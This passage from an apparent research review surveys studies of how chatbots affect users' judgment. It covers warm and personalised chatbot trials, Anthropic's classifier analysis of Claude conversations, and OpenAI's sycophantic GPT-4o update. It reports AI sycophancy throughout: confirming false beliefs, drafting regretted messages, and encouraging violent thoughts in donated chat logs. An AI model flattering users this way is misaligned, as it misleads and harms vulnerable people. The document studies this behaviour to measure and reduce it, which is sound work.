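First impressions can be misleading about how much people will like a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions as more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

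Attachment, by contrast, increased over the weeks. People grew sadder about their conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. After a month, those with a warm version also reported a wish for future AI companionship that was about 6 points out of 100 stronger. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warm versions had made no detectable difference to that wish.

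Repetition is the obvious explanation for the difference, but Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people to the two studies at random. The people who had a single conversation also answered a month after it, while the others had talked to the AI throughout, so some of the difference may come from how recent the last conversation was. The decline in appeal is probably the more dependable result, because it occurred within one group of people over time. A company that chose between versions by asking people after one conversation would overestimate how much they would keep enjoying the warm version.

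The ranking of personalised and non-personalised chatbots may also change with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version used details from a questionnaire, another used summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third used neither. After the first day, people were less inclined to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the third, by 0.41 and 0.35 SD. The gap then narrowed, by about 0.05 SD a day for the questionnaire version, so roughly half of that version's gap remained on the fifth day.

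The first-day result can't be entirely due to the information the AI had, since the version with summaries had none to use yet. Its instructions already differed from the ordinary chatbot's, and that may have been enough to produce the result. Luettgau and colleagues found the opposite ranking weeks after a single conversation, when 77.7% of people reported following personalised advice, compared with 73.6% for advice that wasn't personalised. The studies differ in too many ways to show that time reversed the effect, but a researcher who stopped after day one would have been too confident that personalisation puts people off.

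One change did appear in both short and long studies: people who talked to an AI about their feelings became more willing to choose an AI again. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports this from two five-minute experiments and a 28-day study. In the short experiments, people said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one. Talking to the AI made them more willing to choose it next time, even if they had wanted a human. In the 28-day study, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

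The short experiments also provide some of the missing evidence on people who choose to ask an AI for support. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. An experiment that assigns everyone to a chatbot would therefore understate how good the support seems to those who seek it out, though it would correctly show that even reluctant users can come to like it.

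### Judgment with an AI and after it

The trials so far have mostly measured what people did or preferred, not whether they judged well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured accuracy, but used written medical cases rather than people's own symptoms. They gave 1,298 people ten scenarios and asked what was wrong and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some people had help from one of three AI models, while the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. That is closer to the choice people really face than forbidding them to look anything up.

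Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People struggled to use the same models effectively. In the transcripts of their conversations, the models usually suggested at least one relevant condition, but less often than when they received the whole scenario at once.

Tests that use trick questions to measure reliance on AI would not have revealed this problem, because a participant can give a chatbot all the information it needs by copying the bat-and-ball puzzle word for word. But a person with a headache has to decide what to mention, and may leave out a stiff neck. Laboratory tasks that give the AI a complete question probably overstate how much a capable model will improve the judgment of people who have to describe the problem themselves.

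To test whether using an AI changes how people later judge without it, researchers have to take it away. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an online trial that did this. Its 3,793 participants, some with an AI and some without, worked through five problems that people often get wrong, such as whether to continue a failing project because of the money already spent. Everyone then faced two more problems without AI. This design can show whether the AI improved people's own reasoning or just their answers while they used it, but only over the few minutes that the study lasts.

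Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues gave people five days of chatbot advice, then offered them AI-generated ideas for new uses of a household object. Some of the ideas were impossible, and the researchers told participants that a bonus depended partly on picking plausible ones. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more impossible ideas than those whose chatbot wasn't personalised. Because everyone had used a chatbot, the test can't show whether five days of AI advice make people less critical in general. A school or an employer could test that by giving an AI assistant to a random half of its classes or teams for a term, then setting everyone the same problems without it.

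## Records of conversations with deployed assistants

People in those trials knew that researchers were studying them. Companies that run assistants hold records of millions of conversations that people had for their own reasons. These include rare and serious conversations that researchers running a trial would probably miss or have a duty to prevent. The records show what people asked and what the assistant answered, but much less about whether the answer changed anyone's judgment.

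### How companies study chats without reading them

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its assistant, Claude. An AI model first notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software turns these notes into lists of numbers that are similar for similar topics, and uses them to group the conversations into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster. The system discards clusters that come from too few people, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. An analyst might learn that many users want help with messages to former partners, without seeing any of the messages.

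Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented chats whose topics they knew. It sorted them with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 real conversations costs about $49. But recognising that a chat has misled someone is harder than recognising that it is about divorce, so studies of harm need classifiers with their own definitions, checked separately against human labels.

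The privacy rules also limit researchers, who see each conversation separately and can't follow one person from week to week. But some privacy risk remains, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries of these conversations.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used this approach on 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine someone's judgment:

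- Reality distortion: the user could come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms that the neighbours are spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion: the user could adopt Claude's verdicts on right and wrong in place of their own, for example after asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user could hand over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

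A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where none of this was likely, such as purely technical ones. It passed on 110,233, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary for the public, gives approximate rates:

| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
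|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the rarest kind of distortion at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. A case is rated severe only if the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life, while asking what to do about one important matter can count as moderate. Which kind is most common therefore depends on the severity threshold.

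The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations, the figure was below 1%. An assistant that attracts more programmers will therefore look safer on average, even if it handles conversations about relationships in the same way.

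When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing things. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves and rarely objected to what they got. The risk was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it, but this may be because people in a crisis bring up more of the subjects that Claude handles badly.

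In some conversations, users seemed to have believed the distortion or acted on it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of this for beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and for actions in 0.018%. That is about one in ten of the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, and one in fifty of those with at least moderate potential to distort actions. Some users ended relationships over theories that Claude had confirmed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and later told it "it wasn't me". These rates are too low because many people who regret a message never say so. But the classifier used to find these cases may also have flagged some conversations wrongly, since Sharma and colleagues had only a handful of confirmed examples to check it against.

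### What users' ratings show

Claude users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 rated conversations and found that, for each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with at least moderate distortion potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because users who still hold the belief see no reason to complain.

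The poor ratings after people acted are less informative than they seem, because the classifier identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will seldom click thumbs up. The evidence is weaker still for value judgments, because Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed examples to check the classifier against.

The high ratings are better evidence, but the comparison is between different conversations, often with different people, rather than between two answers to the same question. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, so the mix of topics doesn't explain it. Grateful people might still be more likely both to confide in Claude and to rate it well.

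Training models on such user ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a distorting reply, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were distorting about as often as Claude's answers overall. So this model didn't discourage distortion, but it didn't favour it as much as the raw ratings would suggest.

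### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in the rated ones. The share with at least moderate distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Conversations on risky topics became more common over the period, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. Claude may have attracted more vulnerable users, or people may have become more willing to confide in it. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has been declining across model generations, which makes the newer models a less likely cause.

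The rise could come from Claude getting better at other things. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have distortion potential and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If a new model writes perfect code and those complaints stop, the same 50 conversations make up 8.3% of the total instead of 5%. Software's share of rated conversations did fall during the year, so this probably happened to some extent.

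### How classifier errors distort a rare rate

When real cases are rare, a few mistakes on ordinary conversations can outnumber them. Suppose that 1,000 of 1.3 million conversations are truly severe, and that a classifier catches all of them but also flags 0.1% of the rest:

false alarms = 0.001 × 1,299,000 = 1,299.

The classifier flags 2,299 conversations, more than half of them harmless, so the measured rate is 1 in 565 when the true rate is 1 in 1,300. Even if there were no severe conversations, the measured rate would be 1 in 1,000. When severe conversations are rare, even a very accurate classifier may flag more harmless conversations than severe ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the same warning about its own figures.

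The screening step gives Sharma and colleagues some protection against false alarms, because Opus read only 110,233 conversations. It rated roughly 1,140 of them severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the conversations it read, about 110 of those ratings would be false alarms, too few to matter much, but at 1% nearly all of them could be.

The check against human labels was too small to tell these cases apart. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for distortion and four for risk factors such as vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But a classifier that raised no false alarms on 50 harmless conversations could still raise them on up to about 6% of harmless conversations overall. This sample contained fewer than 50 harmless conversations because Sharma and colleagues deliberately included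 many that looked severe.

Some false positives certainly occurred, because the scale for users who treat Claude as their master also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". In a test on rated conversations, the screener wrongly discarded about 12% of those with at least moderate distortion potential. If it missed severe cases equally often, correcting for this would raise the rate from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 1,150.

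Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. The same caution applies to their projection that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. That figure also depends on other companies' assistants and users resembling Claude's.

### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would measure only the potential for harm. Someone who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative, and is told that he is, might have heard the same from a friend or reached that conclusion alone, and the conclusion might be right. The study has no comparison with the same person without AI, and it can't show whether they left him or were better off a year later. It also has no record of people who never asked, or who stopped using Claude after it disagreed with them.

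*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, so Claude was at most one of several influences on them.

A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people were affected. If everyone had ten conversations in the week, a rate of 1 severe conversation in 1,300 could mean that one user in 130 had a single severe conversation, or that one user in 1,300 had ten. The first case would call for a general change to the assistant, and the second for finding and helping a few people.

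In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users reported at the time, the user rate amounts to about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the figure doesn't show how many it made worse or better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

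OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' positive response. It had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, which it thinks probably contributed to the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

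This A/B test had real users with their own questions, as critics of laboratory tasks ask for, but its results still supported the wrong decision about releasing the update. The realistic setting couldn't make up for measuring whether people liked the model instead of whether it was good for them. We can learn little about judgment from the episode, because OpenAI's account includes no measure of what users came to believe or decide. The test also isn't clear evidence that people like flattery, because the update changed the model's use of memory and recent data too.

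Companies have since measured sycophancy in deployed assistants. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which reports that in early A/B tests sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Anthropic's report on personal guidance covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An AI classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users had pushed back against Claude's first answer.

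These figures describe the assistant, not its users, but they help interpret the experiments. Participants in a "sycophantic" group usually had a chatbot instructed to agree with them throughout. The classifier found no sycophancy in most conversations where people asked Claude for guidance, so the experiments tested an unusually strong form of it. However, the classifier had a fairly high threshold for sycophancy, and it might well have rated a conversation with Conlon and Schwardmann's one-sided baseline chatbot as normal.

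### Chat logs that users donate

Researchers outside the companies can ask people to hand over their chat histories. They can then read whole conversations and follow one person for years, but only for people who agree.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had apparently harmed them psychologically. An AI model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' own about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. If someone admitted to thinking about violence, the chatbot responded with encouragement about one time in three.

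These logs show in detail what can happen, but not how often. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so every log they kept had them. Chandra and colleagues mention a support group that has documented almost 300 such cases, but nobody knows out of how many users. The logs also don't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. To establish that, one would want to know how sycophantic chatbots are towards equally heavy users who stay well.

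Logs from ordinary users can show whether habits change. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, along with 68,000 from public collections. They found that people increasingly leave subjective personal questions to AI. Donors were often unaware that they did this, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. Transcripts alone don't show how people judge their own habits. But people may feel they ought to look unhappy when researchers show them evidence of dependence.

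The choice of dataset affects what a study can find. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), conversations from 300 donors averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a large public collection, so a study of WildChat would miss much of what happens in long conversations. Donors can also come from countries that most experiments leave out. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) checks the safety of medical answers in 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, though a chat log seldom shows what the patient did next.

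Each request for data narrows the sample. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked people's ChatGPT histories to their records on Prolific. Of 2,884 people in an earlier study, 767 donated their chats, and the linked analysis used 425 histories. People with something embarrassing in their chats are presumably less likely to be included.

### Comparison with the laboratory

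Experiments and records of real conversations match most closely on what people like. Claude's users gave more thumbs up to conversations that could distort their judgment, ChatGPT's users liked the April update, and participants in most of the experiments preferred the more agreeable AI. The exception was Conlon and Schwardmann's study, which looked at economic decisions, while the problems in real conversations were concentrated in personal decisions.

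Evidence on whether people notice sycophancy is harder to compare. Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' study didn't notice which chatbot was more agreeable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from people who did notice sycophancy in ChatGPT. Some had pretended to be a second person to see whether the answer changed, and others had checked the answer against books or other models. People who didn't notice sycophancy wouldn't have reported it, so these accounts show that users can detect it but not that they usually do.

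The records and the experiments also point to different causes. Validation was the most common problem in the Claude transcripts, while experiments suggest that one-sided information changes beliefs more than flattery does. This difference may arise partly because omissions are harder to detect in a transcript. A classifier can easily spot "CONFIRMED" in capital letters, but it will have trouble noticing that the assistant never mentioned a good reason for staying in a job. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure such omissions because they had listed the possible arguments for each task beforehand.

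Laboratory experiments and transcripts differ most in their ability to detect small average shifts and rare severe cases. If 1,500 volunteers each had one conversation, and severe cases occurred in 1 in 1,300 conversations, researchers would expect about one case and would have a 32% chance of seeing none. Even if that one conversation in 1,300 moved someone's beliefs by 3 SD, the average would change by only 0.002 SD. Transcripts can reveal such cases, but a shift of 0.1 SD in everyone's confidence would be hard to find in them because no single conversation would look wrong. An assistant could therefore improve most people's decisions a little, as the baseline chatbot seems to have done in the 30 economic tasks, while helping a small number of users to ruin a marriage or lose touch with reality.

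## Combining laboratory and field data

Statisticians have several methods for combining laboratory and field data. Each method assumes something that nobody measured, and for AI assistants these assumptions are usually harder to justify than the calculations.

### Reweighting laboratory effects

The simplest method corrects for the mix of questions. Suppose that consulting an assistant in a laboratory study changes people's average error by −4 points on factual questions, +6 on personal questions and 0 on technical ones. If the study used equal numbers of each, the average effect is +0.7 points, so the assistant seems to do slight harm. Now suppose that 50% of real questions are factual, 10% personal and 40% technical. Then

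field effect = sum over question types of (share of real use × laboratory effect)

= 0.5 × (−4) + 0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = −1.4.

After reweighting, the same laboratory results suggest that the assistant reduces error. Statisticians call this transport, because it applies an effect estimated in one setting to another. Researchers can also reweight by age or experience with AI.

The method assumes that the effect for each type of question is the same in the laboratory and at home. If the assistant added 20 points of error to personal questions at home, instead of 6, the average benefit would disappear. Reweighting also can't estimate an effect that nobody measured. Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks provide 30 effects to reweight, but none of the tasks is a real quarrel with a relative, so no set of weights can estimate the effect for quarrels.

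Each type of question's share of use depends on whether researchers count conversations or hours. A three-hour discussion of a divorce and a request for the capital of Peru each count as one conversation. In the example, if the ratio of factual to technical questions stayed the same, personal questions would have to make up about 27% of use before the assistant did harm on average. They could plausibly make up that share of hours but a smaller share of conversations. Even when the average effect is favourable, people with personal questions still end up with 6 points more error.

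### Learning a conversion rate from past pairs

If laboratories exaggerate effects, reweighting will carry the exaggeration into the field. Researchers could correct for that if they had tested many changes to assistants in both places. They would fit a line to the pairs of effects:

field effect = intercept + slope × laboratory effect + residual.

Suppose that past pairs give an intercept of zero, a slope of 0.5 and residuals with an SD of 0.20. A new laboratory experiment finds an effect of 0.40 SD, with a standard error of 0.10. The predicted field effect is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 SD, and its uncertainty is

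√((0.5 × 0.10)² + 0.20²) = 0.21.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the residuals. Even a laboratory experiment with a million volunteers would only reduce it to 0.20.

A field study then estimates the effect at 0.05 SD, with a standard error of 0.10. To combine the two figures, researchers weight each by one over its squared uncertainty:

combined effect = (0.20 / 0.21² + 0.05 / 0.10²) / (1 / 0.21² + 1 / 0.10²) = 0.08.

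This calculation assumes the field estimate is unbiased, which is reasonable for a randomised trial but not for a comparison of people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. If researchers assign the possible bias in such a comparison an SD of 0.15, the estimate's uncertainty grows from 0.10 to √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18, and the combined effect becomes about 0.12. The 0.15 is a judgment, and researchers should publish it before they see the result, because picking a convenient value afterwards could change the answer substantially.

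Netflix has come closest to doing this routinely. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), its researchers fitted linear models to the effects found in past experiments and used them to build a better stand-in for the outcome the company cares about. They checked the new measure on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the tests it would be used on. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) works out how much weight to give a sensitive stand-in when a noisy direct measure is also available. The direct measure should get more weight in larger experiments, and the stand-in should get more weight the better it has tracked the direct measure in the past.

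Nobody has a comparable collection for AI and human judgment. If laboratory effects varied about as much as the residuals do, ten pairs of laboratory and field results would leave a standard error of at least 0.3 on the slope. An estimated slope of 0.5 would then be compatible with laboratory results carrying over in full or not at all. The studies would also have to measure the outcome being predicted, since the petition experiments found almost no relationship between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. Noise in small laboratory studies also flattens the fitted line, so a slope estimated from them would be too shallow for a large, precise experiment.

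### Short-term measures in place of long-term outcomes

Even a field trial usually ends before anyone knows whether an assistant has changed how someone thinks. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate long-term effects from short-term measures, called surrogates. The method needs an experiment that recorded the surrogates and a second dataset that recorded both the surrogates and the long-term outcome, but not necessarily the treatment. Researchers use the second dataset to learn how the surrogates predict the outcome, then predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

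In the simplest version, the calculation is

long-term effect = sum over surrogates of (effect on the surrogate × how strongly it predicts the outcome).

Suppose a sycophantic assistant makes people 0.20 SD more confident after a conversation and 0.10 SD less inclined to check facts. In a separate survey, one extra SD of confidence predicts 0.3 SD more overconfidence a year later, and one extra SD of fact-checking predicts 0.2 SD less. The estimated effect after a year is

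0.20 × 0.3 + (−0.10) × (−0.2) = 0.08 SD.

This calculation needs three assumptions. The first is that the experiment isolates the treatment's effect, which random assignment ensures. The second is surrogacy, meaning that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the measured surrogates. The third is comparability, meaning that the surrogates predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. Surrogacy is the most likely to fail for AI. For example, an assistant might leave someone's confidence and fact-checking unchanged but gradually replace the friends who used to point out their mistakes. The calculation would miss the effect of losing those friends, and the two datasets could not reveal the error.

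Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in four places in California, where they already knew the long-term results. They set aside the long-term outcomes from Riverside and used the other three places to learn how early employment predicts later employment. Six quarters of data were enough to recover the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. They recommend building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies. Employment is an easy case, though, because early employment is nearly the same thing as later employment, while feeling sure after a chat is much less similar to being overconfident a year later.

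Hidden traits that affect both short-term and long-term outcomes can also distort the link estimated from the survey. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) deals with this problem. Some people are naturally overconfident, so they rate themselves highly after a chat and again a year later. Attributing that link to the chat's effect on confidence would make the 0.3 in the example too large.

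Technology companies have a lot of experience using short-term data to predict longer-term effects. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with effects measured directly at 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have led Netflix to adopt, so much of the agreement must have come from changes with no clear benefit.

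*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts thought effects rarely change direction over time, but named changes to content quality as an exception. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

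Sycophancy could well behave like clickbait. People liked the GPT-4o update of April 2025 at first, so a surrogate based on their ratings would have predicted lasting success. The long-term outcomes in these company studies are also measures like subscriptions and daily visits, so even predicting them perfectly wouldn't show whether users' judgment had improved or worsened. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, including for finding out which surrogates work.

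### Using an experiment to correct field data

Sometimes field data record who used the treatment, but users differ from non-users in ways nobody measured. In *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator*, Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2025) use an experiment to estimate the bias this causes in the field comparison, then remove that bias from the estimated effect on a later outcome.

Their example is class size. The figures come from an earlier version of the work, *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* (2020):

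| Difference in scores, small classes minus regular | Third grade | Eighth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment in Tennessee | +0.181 | Not available |
| Ordinary school records in New York | −0.087 | −0.183 |

In New York, pupils in small classes did worse, perhaps because schools put struggling pupils in them. If the Tennessee result also holds in New York, the third-grade comparison there is wrong by −0.087 − 0.181 = −0.268. In a simple linear version of the method,

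corrected later effect = later field difference − *g* × (early field difference − early experimental effect),

where *g* is how much a one-point difference in early scores predicts in later ones among pupils in classes of the same size. With an invented *g* of 0.8, the corrected eighth-grade effect is −0.183 + 0.8 × 0.268 = +0.03, so the apparent harm turns into a small benefit. Using the full method, Athey and colleagues estimate that cutting class sizes by a quarter raises high school graduation by 0.7 percentage points.

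Athey and colleagues' method requires the same hidden differences to distort both the early and the later outcome, an assumption they call latent unconfoundedness. It also requires the experimental effect to hold for the people in the field data. This second requirement is awkward for research on AI because a gap between a laboratory effect and a field comparison could mean either that AI users differ from other people or that the laboratory effect doesn't carry over. The correction attributes the whole gap to the users, though they acknowledge that the data can't show which explanation is right.

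So this method can't test whether laboratory tasks predict real effects, because it assumes that they do. It would be more useful with a month-long field trial as the experiment and several years of chat records as the field data. The alternative, using statistical adjustments alone, has a poor record. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which standard adjustments often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

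### Correcting AI labels with human ones

All these methods need measurements from real conversations, and for millions of transcripts the measuring has to be done by an AI classifier. Researchers can correct its average error if people label a random sample of the same conversations:

corrected rate = AI's rate in all conversations + (human rate − AI's rate) in the sample.

Suppose the classifier flags sycophancy in 9.0% of 100,000 conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 9.5% and human readers flag 8.0%. The classifier overcounts by 1.5 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected rate is 9.0 − 1.5 = 7.5%. If the classifier and the readers disagree on 2.5% of the sample, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.86 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the classifier would take nearly 3,000 human labels.

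The same idea works for experiments, where the quantity of interest is a difference between groups. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several such estimators improve precision, and provides software for dividing a budget between human data and AI predictions. When comparing transcripts from different versions of an assistant, researchers should estimate the correction separately for each version. A classifier that labels warmth as sycophancy will wrongly flag more transcripts from a warm version than from a cool one, so a single correction for both would leave a false difference in sycophancy between them.

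Rare harms need a different sample, since 1,000 randomly chosen conversations may not include a single severe one. Researchers can instead have people read 500 conversations that the classifier flagged and 500 that it didn't, and weight the results to represent the full collection. But if the classifier flagged 500 of 100,000 conversations, each unflagged one in the sample represents 199, so finding one missed case would suggest that the classifier had missed roughly 200. Even if people found no missed cases in the sample, the classifier could still have missed many in the full collection.

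Human labels are also limited by what the readers notice. If they can't tell that an assistant left out the best argument against a plan, the correction will repeat their mistake across all 100,000 conversations. Labeling also requires people to read private conversations, which systems such as Clio are designed to avoid.

### Designs that supply the missing data

Better data would make some of these assumptions unnecessary. The most direct design is to have the same people do a laboratory task and share their real conversations. Researchers could then see whether those who follow bad advice on trick questions also follow it at home. Measurement error would hide part of the relationship:

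observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task × reliability of field measure).

If the true correlation is 0.4 and half the variance in each measure is noise, the observed correlation would be 0.2. Detecting it would take about 190 people, compared with about 50 if the measures had no noise. Such a study would identify who is susceptible, but it wouldn't show whether average effects carry over. To test that, researchers would have to randomise the assistant's behaviour both in the task and at home. Each version tested would give the linking model one pair of effects, one from the laboratory and one from the field.

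Companies already randomise changes inside their assistants. They could add a questionnaire some weeks later that measured judgment instead of satisfaction. A company's help matters because the study would need so many people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD, it would need about 39,000 people per group. If one user in twenty answers the questionnaire, the company must include about 780,000 per group. Low response would also bias the results if, say, people annoyed by the assistant were less likely to answer.

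Randomly assigning individuals can give misleading results when they share what an assistant told them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of assignment to fit how people influence one another. In an office, that would mean giving a whole team the same version of the assistant, which would require more participants.

Outside researchers who can't change an assistant can still encourage a random group to use one, perhaps with a free subscription. Some people will ignore the offer, and others would have used AI anyway, so researchers divide:

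effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in share using AI.

If the offer raises use from 40% to 55% and average overconfidence by 0.015 SD, the effect of use is 0.015 / 0.15 = 0.10 SD. This estimate applies only to people who started using AI because of the offer, and it assumes that the offer affected overconfidence only by changing AI use and discouraged nobody from using AI. People who already use AI every night, the group many critics worry about, contribute nothing to the estimate. When an offer changes the behaviour of only 15% of people, the study needs about 44 times (1 / 0.15²) as many participants as one in which everyone complies.

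When a company releases a new model to some people before others, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing the change among early recipients with the change among those still waiting. If overconfidence rises from 12 to 15 points in a region with the new model and from 11 to 13 in a region without it, the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 point. This assumes that both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The assumption is doubtful if paying customers get the model first, because they may already have been changing how they use AI. Releasing the model in a random order would solve this problem at almost no cost to the company.

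### Consent, privacy and company control

A study that deliberately makes an assistant flatter people needs their consent, even though people accept software updates without being asked about each one. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the ordinary assistant with a less sycophantic version, so that no group gets a worse assistant than the one the company already sells. They still need permission to link a user's chats with questionnaires, and the user's consent doesn't cover other people described in the chats, such as a sister or boss.

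Asking permission also changes who takes part, as it did with the donated ChatGPT histories. Researchers can reweight donors to match everyone who was asked, but only on traits they recorded, which probably don't include reluctance to show one's chats to a stranger. The company could instead run the researchers' code on its own servers and release only totals. More people might agree to that, but nobody outside the company could then read a puzzling conversation to find out what happened.

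Companies also decide which studies take place. A company that can veto publication will tend to release reassuring results, which would bias the published record in the same way that selective publication inflated the effects reported in academic nudge studies. OpenAI took part in the 28-day study of emotional conversations, so cooperation is possible. Before the data exist, outside researchers should insist on a public plan and the right to publish whatever they find.

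### AI forecasts of experimental results

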